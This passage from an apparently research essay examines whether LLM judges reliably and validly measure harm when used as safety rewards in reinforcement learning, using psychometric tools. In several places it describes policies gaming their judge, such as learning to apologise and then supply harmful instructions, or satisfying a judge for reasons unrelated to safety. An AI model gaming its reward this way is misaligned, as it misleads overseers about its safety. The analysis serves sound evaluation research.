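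All of these are shares of the variance of a benchmark average, and averaging has already removed most of the variance from some sources. A judge's odd reactions to single responses largely cancel out over 141 responses, but its severity still affects the average in full. Messing's formula therefore divides the response × judge component by the number of responses, but not the judge component. Reversing that division to compare the two components for a single response gives 16.7 × 141 / 43.8, so the variance from the judges' particular reactions was about 54 times the variance from their severity. Messing does not report this ratio, and the severity estimate behind it is rough because there were only three judges, but the order of magnitude matters for anyone who scores responses one at a time. Messing notes that rerun noise is also large for individual responses and almost vanishes from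 the average.

The answer changes again when the object of measurement is a whole chatbot. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of general answer quality, with nine judges scoring up to 59 systems from 0 to 5 (a system being a model with a particular prompt set-up). The interesting component here is system × judge, a judge's fondness for one system's answers across the board. More questions do nothing to reduce it, so with one judge the coefficient has a ceiling:

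highest possible coefficient with one judge = system / (system + system × judge)

On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges and 0.80 with only the six current models, so a coefficient means little without a list of the judges it generalises over. A policy before and after training counts as two systems in this sense. If the judge is biased towards the new policy's style, adding more test prompts will not reveal the bias.

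The ceiling rose to 0.99, almost no limit, when Anand asked judges to choose the better of two answers instead of giving a score. That result comes from 11 systems, and the comparisons introduced an order bias, with the same system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

### The same components when the score is a reward

None of these studies decomposed a judge's scores while the judge was supplying a reward. The following inference from the formulas uses invented numbers.

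Because GRPO compares each reward with the mean of its group, the object of measurement is one response among others to the same prompt. If a severe judge takes 0.1 off every reward, the group mean also falls by 0.1, the standard deviation stays the same, and every advantage is unchanged. Harshness towards a whole topic cancels too, since all eight responses share the topic. The largest entry in Messing's table would have no effect on the policy. The response × judge component does not cancel, because it changes which of the eight responses scores highest.

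The cancellation works for graded rewards, such as one minus the probability of harm, but not for a judge that answers yes or no. Such a judge applies its severity as a threshold, and a stricter threshold changes the pattern of verdicts, or even flags all eight responses and leaves nothing to compare. Severity also doesn't cancel when the training compares the score with something outside the group, as when *Safe RLHF* holds the average cost under a limit. Nor does it cancel in OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a judge that adds a constant to every safety score increases the weight on helpfulness.

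The generalizability coefficient is the right one for the graded case. Suppose the variance components within a group are 0.50 for response, 0.20 for response × judge, 0.05 for response × wording and 0.10 for the residual, which we treat as chance variation between runs. With one judge called once, the coefficient is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10), or 0.59.

| Design | Calls per response | Generalizability coefficient |
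|---|---|---|
| One judge, one wording, one run | 1 | 0.59 |
| One judge, one wording, ten runs | 10 | 0.66 |
| One judge, one wording, unlimited runs | – | 0.67 |
| Three judges, same wording, one run each | 3 | 0.77 |
| Three judges, a different wording each, one run each | 3 | 0.81 |

Averaging ten runs of the same judge reduces the residual to 0.01 but doesn't change the 0.20 that comes from the choice of judge. Averaging three different judges reduces the total error more and takes fewer calls, assuming that the judges don't share their mistakes. Wording the instructions differently for each judge reduces the error a little further and requires no extra calls.

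A developer who checked this judge only by rerunning it would get a much more reassuring result. The judge's stable quirks repeat across reruns and so look like signal, and the runs would correlate at (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 0.85, or 0.88. A developer who has chosen this judge and has no interest in others might defend that number. Kishore explains that a researcher may declare the models fixed, which moves their interaction with the responses from error to signal, but the scores then describe those particular models' judgments. A developer who wants the policy to avoid harm, not just score well with gpt-4o-mini, has to count the 0.20 as error.

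The G-study's results also depend on which responses it includes. A set that mixes cake recipes with bomb recipes has a large response component because the prompts differ so much. GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so a coefficient calculated on the mixed set will overstate how well the judge separates eight attempts at the same question. Using the variance within each prompt's group avoids this problem.

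### Reruns, paraphrases and rival judges

The cheapest of these checks is to ask the same judge the same question again. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, did this 100 times per question, changing only the random seed. Three small open models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, had to choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions. The researchers summarised the consistency with McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychometrics:

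ω = (Σλᵢ)² / [ (Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢ ]

Each run i has a loading λᵢ, which is how strongly its verdicts follow the judge's underlying assessment, and an error variance θᵢ. (The full formula also has a term for errors correlated between runs, which the researchers assume to be zero.) Omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 depending on the judge, the benchmark and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Omega was 0.99 on an easier task, in which the judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether a response matched it.

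The middle values are hard to interpret. As written, the formula gives the reliability of the total over all 100 runs. If 100 equally good runs together reach 0.70, a single run has a reliability of about 0.02, so its verdicts would be almost random. That is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that three judges choosing among five answers typically agreed 43% of the time. Omega is also meant for numerical data, but these verdicts were letters, and 55 questions is a small sample for estimating 100 loadings. The values are more useful for comparing settings than for checking against a textbook standard.

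At temperature zero, omega was exactly 1 for every judge because each judge repeated its own answers, leaving no variation to measure. A developer can get the same false impression of perfect consistency by rerunning a judge through a service that stores old answers and sends them back. Anand found that 99.8% of repeated calls had at first returned identical text because the service between the researcher and the models was doing this.

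Changing the response's phrasing or the judge is a stricter test of reliability. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did both for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They collected GPT-4o-mini's responses to 300 prompts that asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and to 56 prompts about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. Six judge models then answered six yes-or-no questions about every response. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the six judges, in English.

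| Question | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges agreed no better than chance on whether advice was safe, although the average pair gave the same verdict 74% of the time. Much of the disagreement seems to come from one model. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. A good part of this is severity, in the terms above, but it arises because Haiku applied a different definition of "safe". Averaging its verdicts with those of the other five would produce a compromise between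 two definitions, and nobody had chosen that compromise.

Agreement on overt harm was higher, at 0.60, but GPT-4o-mini refused most of those prompts. Judging whether a response was safe was therefore nearly the same as judging whether it was a refusal, which judges do well. The sample provides little evidence of how well they would agree on violent content that a model had actually written, or on half-refusals like the apologetic one about the email account.

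Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each advice response in ten ways and checked whether a judge's verdict stayed the same. On the safety question, alpha ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Haiku, yet Command A gave matching verdicts to 98% of the pairs of rewrites and Haiku to only 85%. Command A's alpha is low because it called nearly everything safe, which lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa. Some changes in verdict may also have been correct, because two of the ten rewrites made the response's recommendation more emphatic or more hesitant, and a firm recommendation about someone's loan or visa is arguably less safe than a hedged one.

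The same judges rated overt harm somewhat more consistently when the text changed language. Across English and five translations, alpha on the safety question ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. Command A again had the lowest alpha, though its raw agreement was 95%.

### One judge under one wording

All of the designs so far vary the judge, the wording of its instructions, the response's phrasing or the run. Many teams want a reliability figure but have only one set of verdicts, from one judge with one prompt. Psychometrics has several statistics that can be calculated from such a set, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that they measure something other than reliability.

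The most familiar is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which two psychometricians published in 1937 for exams made of right-or-wrong questions. It applies directly to a judge that works through a checklist, like the graders that answer OpenAI's yes-or-no propositions. For K checklist lines,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [ 1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (variance of the total scores) ]

where pⱼ is the share of responses that the judge marks as satisfying line j. The coefficient is high when responses that satisfy one line tend to satisfy the others.

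Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from ready-made sentences, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist lines was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180. It was wrong on 4.72% of the lines, nearly always because it credited an answer with a point the answer did not contain. KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts.

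A perfect judge could also get 0.52, so the figure doesn't measure the judge's reliability. The formula has terms for responses and checklist lines but none for judges. With one judge under one wording, the judge is the same in every cell of the table and adds no variance of its own. Its mistakes become part of the other components and can't be separated out.

Zhu acknowledges that the near-identical values are partly luck. Errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47 if they had been scattered across responses. Instead, several errors often fell in the same response. This made responses look more consistently good or bad than they were and pushed the coefficient back up, so a judge can appear more reliable because its errors cluster.

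KR-20 depends mostly on how much the responses vary in quality. Zhu simulated judges with the same 4.72% error rate and changed only how much the responses differed, and KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68. In another pair of simulations, a judge with a 10% error rate scored 0.45 and one with a 20% error rate scored 0.46, because the second judge rated a more varied set of responses.

Two other statistics look more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a pass-or-fail decision is right. One is a dependability index for a pass mark λ, usually written Φ(λ):

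Φ(λ) = (mean squared distance of true scores from λ) / (mean squared distance of observed scores from λ)

Φ(λ) is easy to mistake for the probability of deciding correctly because it lies between 0 and 1 and rises when scores are far from the pass mark. With a pass mark of five lines out of ten, Haiku's decision was correct for 92.8% of the responses, but Φ(λ) was 0.60. For the error-free verdicts, which are always correct, Φ(λ) was 0.54.

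The other statistic, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, really is a probability, but of a different event. It treats the ten checklist lines as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often a decision based on them would match one based on the whole pool. Exam boards need this estimate because next year's paper will have different questions. At the same pass mark, the statistic was 0.81 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.78 for the error-free verdicts. Both fall short of 1 almost entirely because the checklist has only ten lines, so improving the judge would hardly change them.

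Zhu concludes that claims about the judge require either correct labels or varied wording of its instructions. With labels, a developer can report the judge's error rate for each checklist line. In this set, 5 of the 130 lines produced 29% of the mistakes. Without labels, a developer can have the judge score the same responses under several paraphrases of its instructions. This works even for a judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because the paraphrases still change its answers. Three paraphrases are too few. In Zhu's simulations of such a judge with three paraphrases, the estimated wording component averaged the correct value of 0.18, but its standard deviation across studies was also 0.18. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases. Zhu has not yet run the paraphrase study on a real judge, but the argument about KR-20 does not depend on it.

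### Item response theory

A more elaborate approach tries to estimate the judge's behaviour and the responses' quality separately. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models the chance of each exam result from the candidate's ability and the properties of the question. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put the judged text in the place of the candidate, and each wording of the judge's instructions in the place of a question. The probability that the judge gives a text a score of at least k is

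P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the hidden quality of the text, the same under every wording. The threshold βₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes more likely than not, so a severe wording has high thresholds. The discrimination α is how sharply the score responds to quality near a threshold. For a graded reward in GRPO, a shift in all the thresholds would mostly cancel within the group, but low discrimination would give good and bad responses similar rewards, so their ranking would depend on noise.

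Choi and colleagues compared the original instructions with versions containing typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They derived two figures. The first is how much the quality estimates within each score level change in spread from one version to another, and they accept a coefficient of variation up to 0.10. The second is marginal reliability:

ρ = (variance of the estimated qualities) / (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates)

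They require ρ of at least 0.7, and read a lower value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". None of the seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, met both standards on every criterion. The models rated summaries, chat replies and images, but made no safety judgments. When rating images, they had ρ between 0.80 and 0.96 even though they were very sensitive to small edits in the instructions.

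Zhu objects to this reading of ρ because ρ is a ratio with the spread of quality in its numerator, which gives it the same problem as KR-20. Varying the wording does isolate the judge's contribution, but any ratio calculated from that contribution still depends on which texts the researcher collected. The results of Choi and colleagues support the objection. When seven models judged whether chat replies were understandable, a yes-or-no question, their ρ values were all between 0.34 and 0.53. GPT-4o scored 0.48 on that question but 0.92 on the relevance of summaries. If nearly every reply was understandable, even an excellent judge would have found little variation to detect. The rating scale also affects ρ. With no change in GPT-4o's capability, its ρ for how natural a reply sounded rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point scale.

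Safety judges are especially prone to this problem because their verdicts are often yes or no and most responses from a reasonably safe model are harmless. A good judge could therefore easily fail the 0.7 standard.

Training makes the problem worse because the policy's eight responses to a prompt grow more alike as it improves. If the response variance in the invented example falls from 0.50 to 0.10 and the judge stays the same, the coefficient drops from 0.59 to 0.22 for one judge and from 0.77 to 0.40 for three. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales the remaining differences back up to full size. Late in such a run with one judge, almost four fifths of the variance in the advantages would come from the judge's quirks, the wording and chance. Anand saw a comparable effect between chatbots. When only current frontier models were compared, differences between systems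 made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four question sets. A developer who measures reliability once, before training, on a varied set of responses will therefore get a figure that overstates the judge's reliability for most of the run.

Reporting the variance components themselves avoids part of this problem. For example, a response × judge variance of 0.20 can be compared between studies that use the same scale, even if the spread of their responses differs.

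A bias shared by every judge under every wording stays in the numerator of the generalizability coefficient. If they all give lower harm scores to responses that apologise, the effect looks like a real difference between responses and raises the coefficient. Kishore planted such a bias in the simulated ratings by making the models, but not the human raters, reward longer emails. The response component was 1.09 for the models and 0.87 for the humans, and part of the difference came from length. The generalizability coefficient for three models and four wordings was 0.93, and the averaged model scores correlated with the human ones at 0.88. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with email length.

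## What would it mean for a judge to measure harm?

A developer needs a definition of harm to check whether a judge measures it. At least five definitions are available, and they often lead to different answers.

Suppose the policy responds to the request about the neighbour's email account by saying it would love to help, then suggests going to the login page and typing passwords until one works. The policy has fully agreed to help, but its advice is almost useless. The table compares this response with the one that apologises and then gives working instructions.

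| A response is harmful to the extent that it… | Eager but useless | Apologetic but working |
|---|---|---|
| fails to refuse | Harmful | Safe, if the apology passes for a refusal |
| does what the request asked | Harmful | Harmful |
| would help someone who means harm | Safe | Harmful |
| could lead to severe damage | Hardly at all | Moderately: one person's private mail |
| breaches the written policy | Depends on the policy | Harmful under almost any policy |

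The first two definitions differ when a response changes the subject, since it neither refuses nor complies. Severity is ambiguous because a judge may rate the topic instead of the text, and would then give the same score to working and non-working instructions for entering someone else's account. Whether an answer violates policy depends on the rule. A rule against any such instructions covers both answers, while a rule against meaningful help covers only the working one.

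Real judges also use different definitions of harm. Lee and colleagues asked their judge whether the content meaningfully helps cause harm, which is the third definition, while the safety score in OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 uses the fifth. A judge that flags the eager answer is correct if harm means willingness, but raises a false alarm if it means usefulness. Two studies that define harm differently could therefore correctly report different false-alarm rates for the same judge on the same responses.

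Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measure some of these concepts separately. They put 200 open-ended questions about hazardous chemistry and biology to each of 12 commercial models. A simple filter set aside refusals and empty replies. A judge model then scored the rest from 0 to 100 for severity, by which Jin and colleagues mean how complete the content is, how easily someone could carry it out, how obtainable the materials are and how far it goes beyond public sources. That is closer to usefulness than to severity in the table. They combine the two results as

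expected harm = (share of questions answered) × (average severity of those answers)

In an invented example, a model that answers 10% of the questions with an average severity of 60 has an expected harm of 6, and so does a model that answers 60% with an average severity of 10. A judge that scores only refusals would rate the first model far safer. In the actual results, the models that best resisted repeated pressure did not give less usable content when they complied. Twelve models are too few for precise correlations, but the finding is a reason not to treat refusal as a stand-in for how useful the answers are.

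Their filter counts a reply as a refusal if the first 500 characters contain any refusal phrase from a fixed list, regardless of what follows. If the apology about the email account contained such a phrase, the working instructions after it would add nothing to the model's expected harm.

Usefulness is probably the closest of the five to what people worry about. A developer can still reasonably penalise an eager but useless answer, since it may be useless only because the policy lacks capability, and a more capable model with the same willingness would give instructions that work. But the developer should then call the score willingness and validate it as such. None of the five measures the damage that occurs, which also depends on the user's intent and on where the model is deployed, as Jin and colleagues point out.

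### Theories of validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, for which there is no perfect measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a postulated attribute a construct. Researchers give it meaning by stating how it relates to other constructs and to things they can observe. These relations form a "nomological network", and researchers check the test against the network's predictions. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, for example, its scores should correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, and with their friends' ratings of how tense they are. The scores should not correlate with social class or career aims, since that would suggest the test measures academic ambition.

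If harm means usefulness, the network might include the predictions that scores should fall when someone deletes the one step that makes the instructions work, be higher for answers that get a novice further, and stay the same when someone adds an apology. A developer who defines harm as failure to refuse would reject the last prediction if the apology amounted to a refusal. Cronbach and Meehl foresaw such disputes. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require researchers to state their network clearly enough for others to reject it.

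They also show how to put an upper limit on validity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. Likewise, if a judge's harm scores correlate at 0.40 with length in a set of responses chosen so that length and harm are unrelated, then at least 16% of the reliable variance in those scores has nothing to do with harm.

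Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) widened the idea of validity to a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. In this view, validity is a property of the interpretation, not of the test itself. Two flaws threaten validity, construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the concept, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something unrelated to the concept affects the scores. A harm judge has the first flaw if it recognises weapons but not fraud, and the second if an apology changes its scores.

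Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, found this much too elaborate. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other measures don't establish validity. A refusal detector's scores will correlate well with harm on any set of responses in which the refusals are harmless and the rest are harmful, but the scores depend on whether a response is a refusal, not on whether it is harmful. Researchers should therefore study the process that leads from the attribute to the score. Starting this is unusually easy with a judge, since anyone can rewrite a response so that only its harmfulness changes and run the judge again.

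The causal account has two difficulties when the attribute is harm. First, harmfulness may not be a single attribute, given the five definitions above. Usefulness to a wrongdoer and breach of a particular policy are better candidates. Second, the short definition allows other things to affect the judge's score. A judge that responds to both the instructions and the apology satisfies the definition, even though its response to the apology could make it unusable as a reward.

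### Do consequences belong to validity?

These accounts differ most over whether the consequences of using the scores affect validity. For Borsboom and colleagues, a thermometer that people misuse still measures temperature. Messick includes consequences but rejected the idea of a separate "consequential validity". For him, a bad result counts against validity only if it comes from one of the two flaws he identified. Suppose that training on a judge's scores makes a model refuse to discuss medicine doses. If the judge reacted to the word "overdose", the refusals are evidence of irrelevant variance. If the written policy forbids all advice on doses and the judge applied it correctly, the measurement was sound and the written policy needs changing.

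The US professional standards for testing are consistent with Messick's view insofar as they define validity by how well evidence and theory support interpreting scores "for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that this definition combines two incompatible concerns, and that support for what a score means should be treated separately from support for a particular use of it.

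Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this wider view of construct validity into research on the fairness of computer systems, and Chehbouni and colleagues apply their version to language model judges. It has seven components. Scores should look plausible (face validity), cover the whole concept (content), agree with other measures of it (convergent) and not pick up other concepts (discriminant). They should also predict related outcomes (predictive) and fit what researchers already believe about the concept (hypothesis). The seventh component, consequential validity, concerns the effects of using the scores. Messick had wanted to keep these effects within a single concept of validity, but this version lists them separately.

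When a judge's score is used as a reward, much of this dispute is about terminology. Whichever side is right, a developer has to find out both what the score means and what training on it does, and good evidence about one cannot replace evidence about the other. Cizek's separation of these questions is useful because it makes it harder to present an accuracy figure as a justification for training.

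### From a verdict to a better model

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned validation into a practical procedure. The user of a test writes down every inference between the raw performance and the final decision, and looks for evidence for each. If one inference fails, the proposed use is unsupported, however strong the others are. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who assess trainees, applies Kane's steps to exams. Scoring requires well-made questions and trained raters. Generalising from one exam to others like it requires good sampling and reliability, and extending the result to real life requires realistic tasks.

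A safety reward requires the same kinds of inference.

| Inference | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From verdict to score | The number in the reward records how the judge applied the chosen definition | Instructions that state the definition; fixed rules for middle labels, empty replies and unreadable verdicts |
| From score to other judges and wordings | Another acceptable judge or wording would give about the same score | Variance components among responses to the same prompt |
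| From score to harm | Differences in score come from differences in harm, as defined | Both error rates against labels from people who applied that definition; edits that change only the harm or only the style; the same checks on responses from late in training |
| From score to a better model | Training on the score makes the policy less harmful without making it refuse needlessly | A comparison with the same model trained in another way, measured by people or by a reference judge, a second judge whose scores never enter the reward |

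The refusal filter in *FUSE* would invalidate the first inference for the apologetic answer, because no judge would score the instructions. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) distinguishes the tasks an exam might reasonably have set from the wider domain that people want to know about, and the second and third inferences differ in the same way. Kishore's simulated models, which all favoured long emails, did well on the second inference and less well on the third.

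Accuracy alone cannot support the last inference. Messick recounts Kane's example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Even if the test measures algebra perfectly, the placement makes sense only if weak students do better taking the remedial course than going straight to calculus. Similarly, a judge may be accurate on every response anyone has labelled, and training a model with that judge as the reward may still work less well than training it on good examples.

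Training also changes the thing being measured. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a milder case, in which teachers coach pupils for a test. The rise in scores supports the test if the pupils' schoolwork improves too, but if only their test-taking improves, the test is a poor measure of ability. Reinforcement learning is coaching on a much larger scale, so a rising reward is evidence of less harm only if an independent measure of harm also falls. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* applies this argument to leaderboards of systems that have a language model judge built into them. Because the systems can learn to satisfy the judge, it is useful inside them but becomes unreliable for comparing them. The paper calls a judge's score "an extrapolation, not a measurement" outside the conditions in which someone has checked it.

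### Did developers adopt judges too early?

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted language model judges before establishing that they were valid. Papers that use judges tend to assume that judges can replace human raters, evaluate capably, scale and cost little. The evidence for the first assumption is usually a correlation with human ratings, which shows only convergent validity, and the human ratings may themselves be poor. The position paper's main example is SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5, following a written definition. Of three later papers that tested judges on this collection, one used a muddled version of that definition, one used its own and one gave none. The judges also used different scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. With such different definitions and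 scales, it is hard to know what a correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings shows.

Their argument about safety judges concerns discriminant validity. Small changes of style can reverse a safety judge's verdict, and they conclude that these judges rely on features only loosely connected with harm, such as whether the response refuses. The experiments support a slightly weaker claim. If an apology changes a verdict, the apology affects the score, but harm may affect it too. In that case the judge is a contaminated measure of harm rather than no measure at all, and how much the contamination matters depends on the size of each effect.

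They also object that developers use judges at several stages, to write training data, label it and test the result. When the models at these stages are closely related, they may share preferences, and a trained model can then score well for reasons unrelated to safety. This is a strong objection to testing a policy with the judge that trained it or with a closely related model. The paper's other prediction is that judges suited to finding a model's faults may produce only superficial safety when used to correct them. This is plausible, but the paper is a position paper and offers no experiment of its own to support it. The authors do not want to abandon judges, and they accept that good ones could spare people from having to read traumatic material.

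The best reply is that a proxy only has to do the job it was chosen for. Cronbach and Meehl accept this when the only aim is prediction. An employer, for example, need not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as scores on a block test predict something that matters at work. Jin and colleagues take a similar approach to their judge. Three experts agreed closely on how harmful responses were (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge roughly kept the experts' order, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but its scores were 18.4 points too high on the 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to rank models, not to state how dangerous any of them is.

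A developer can defend a reward in the same way. Training on a refusal detector might well make an overly compliant model safer, even though the detector doesn't measure how useful an answer is to a wrongdoer. A controlled comparison could show this without any theory of harm. Some faults wouldn't affect training, such as scoring every answer 18 points too high in a graded GRPO reward. Ranking errors would still matter, and eight answers to one prompt are probably harder to rank than answers from a dozen different models.

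The reply is weaker when a judge is used as a reward than when it is used for ranking. A model trained on the judge's scores is like an applicant who has practised with blocks for weeks before a block test, and the test predicts less about such applicants. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has measured a correlation, and so needs some idea of what the test measures. A developer who starts a longer run, or moves to a stronger model or a new topic, is in the same position. The refusal detector may have made the last model safer because that model learned to refuse, but the next model may learn to apologise and then give the harmful instructions anyway.

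## Do judges respond to harm or to wording and tone?

If harm means usefulness to a wrongdoer, removing the apology from the answer about the neighbour's email account should not change a valid judge's verdict, but removing the step that gets past the password should. A very small edit can change the harm. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) pairs a photo of a railing at a cliff edge with two questions that differ by one word, one about standing behind the railing and the other about standing beyond it.

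### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn these two requirements into a pair of rates. Applied to harm, they are

S (invariance) = share of harm-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R (sensitivity) = share of harm-changing edits after which the verdict changes

S and R are measured on separate sets of edits, so a judge can have any combination of the two. A judge that kept its verdict after 100 added apologies could still change it after all of 100 deleted steps, or after none of them. A judge that labels everything safe never changes its verdict, so its S is 1 and its R is 0. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1.

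Real judges can come close to the "always safe" case. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models treat requests that would shift power, compared a judge's harm verdicts with human labels on 60 responses. A majority of annotators marked six of the responses harmful, while the judge marked none. Agreement was 90% but kappa was zero, and the paper left the harm verdicts out of its results. The judge would probably have done very well on a test that only added apologies to those responses and checked whether its verdicts changed.

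Chen and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that no single number can separate a valid judge from these two broken ones. They note that averaging S and R gives both broken judges 0.5, but S + R − 1 is 0 for both and 1 for a perfect judge, much like Youden's index. That number doesn't show which rate is low, and the remedies differ, so it makes sense to publish both S and R.

R also has a gap, since it counts any change of verdict, whatever the direction. A judge that passes the working instructions and flags the broken ones gets both wrong but still counts as sensitive. A developer should also check the direction of each change.

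### Seven judges and scientific overclaiming

Chen and colleagues measured both rates for scientific overclaiming rather than harm. A typical edit extends a claim that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin to all basins, or deletes the "may". One model wrote the edits, a model from a different family checked them, and three people decided whether each edit made the claim go beyond its evidence. Seven judge models from other families then graded the sentences.

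Any judge can become more sensitive by reacting to smaller differences, but this makes it less invariant. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers asked for graded scores and set each judge's threshold so that S, the share of verdicts that held when an edit left the claim unchanged, was at least 0.90. S averaged 0.945, while R, the share of edits changing the claim that the judge detected, averaged 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093. The judges detected a strengthened quantifier, such as "some" becoming "all", 44.5% of the time, but a deleted hedge only 21% of the time. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that deletions would be hard to detect because they leave no word to react to.

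The judges did respond to overclaiming, changing their verdict about six times as often when the claim changed as when it didn't. The figure for S makes them look somewhat better than they are, because it covers only edits to formatting, formality and the order of clauses. The researchers had planned five kinds of harmless edit but dropped the two that made the text longer, because annotators could not agree that these left the claim unchanged.

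These numbers can't be applied to safety judges, because losing a "may" is a subtle change, and a judge that misses it might easily notice a missing step in a recipe for poison. Most of the seven judges were also small, cheap models. Parts of the study are unfinished, though this doesn't affect the two averages. The paper describes four subject domains but gives no separate results for them. Its abstract reports how a demand for accuracy affects the two kinds of overclaiming, but the results section marks that experiment as not measured. The researchers had also not yet run their planned tests of ensembles and repeated voting.

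### The two-sided test on harmful content

Chen and colleagues cite a smaller study that had made edits of both kinds, some of them to harmful text, although they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured sensitivity before. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on four benchmarks. Two of these concern harmful answers. HarmBench covers many kinds of harm, and FORTRESS covers threats to national security and public safety. For each response, GPT-4o-mini wrote a version that kept the topic but reversed the correct label, and other versions that changed only the layout, wording or length. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected label.

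| Version of the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label reversed | 63% | 50% |
| Layout changed (three kinds) | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrased | 72% | 58% |
| Lengthened | 77% | 65% |
| Exact copy, judged repeatedly | 68% | 83% |

On FORTRESS, the judges were correct on about half of the responses whose harm had changed, as random guessing would be. But each benchmark contributed only about ten responses, and the 95% confidence interval for a single judge that gets five out of ten right is 19% to 81%. The rows also don't report S and R, because a judge that was wrong about the original and is still wrong about the paraphrase fails the paraphrase test without changing its verdict. On HarmBench, the judges did slightly better on paraphrases than on exact copies, so the rewording probably didn't reduce their accuracy much.

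The reversed labels are also doubtful because they depend on GPT-4o-mini having written harmful text on request. Another model, usually Gemini 3 Pro, checked the result, and a human reviewer then accepted all these versions unchanged. In the fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, where the judges read records of an AI agent at work, the reviewer corrected 14 of 16 transcripts that were supposed to contain a violation, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered. These corrected transcripts are probably the best test among the four benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet on this benchmark, missed 5 of the 16 violations, and the other three judges missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 transcripts without a violation, and the others wrongly flagged 1 each.

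People should decide which edits change the correct verdict. In an early version of Chen and colleagues' pipeline, the checking model rejected all 12 edits that had made a claim more forceful. Each time, its response was that the wording had changed but that the change did not matter. A test set that keeps only the changes a model recognizes as meaningful will make judges look more sensitive than they are. People are also an imperfect standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes two equivalent requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems that received harm ratings of 100 and 0.

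A larger two-sided study changes the judge's written policy and leaves the conduct alone. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave five judges records of AI agents to label safe or unsafe. In one arm they reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree that each new version meant the same. In the other they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. Because judges sometimes change their verdict when nothing has changed, the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened on identical reruns:

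excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate on identical reruns

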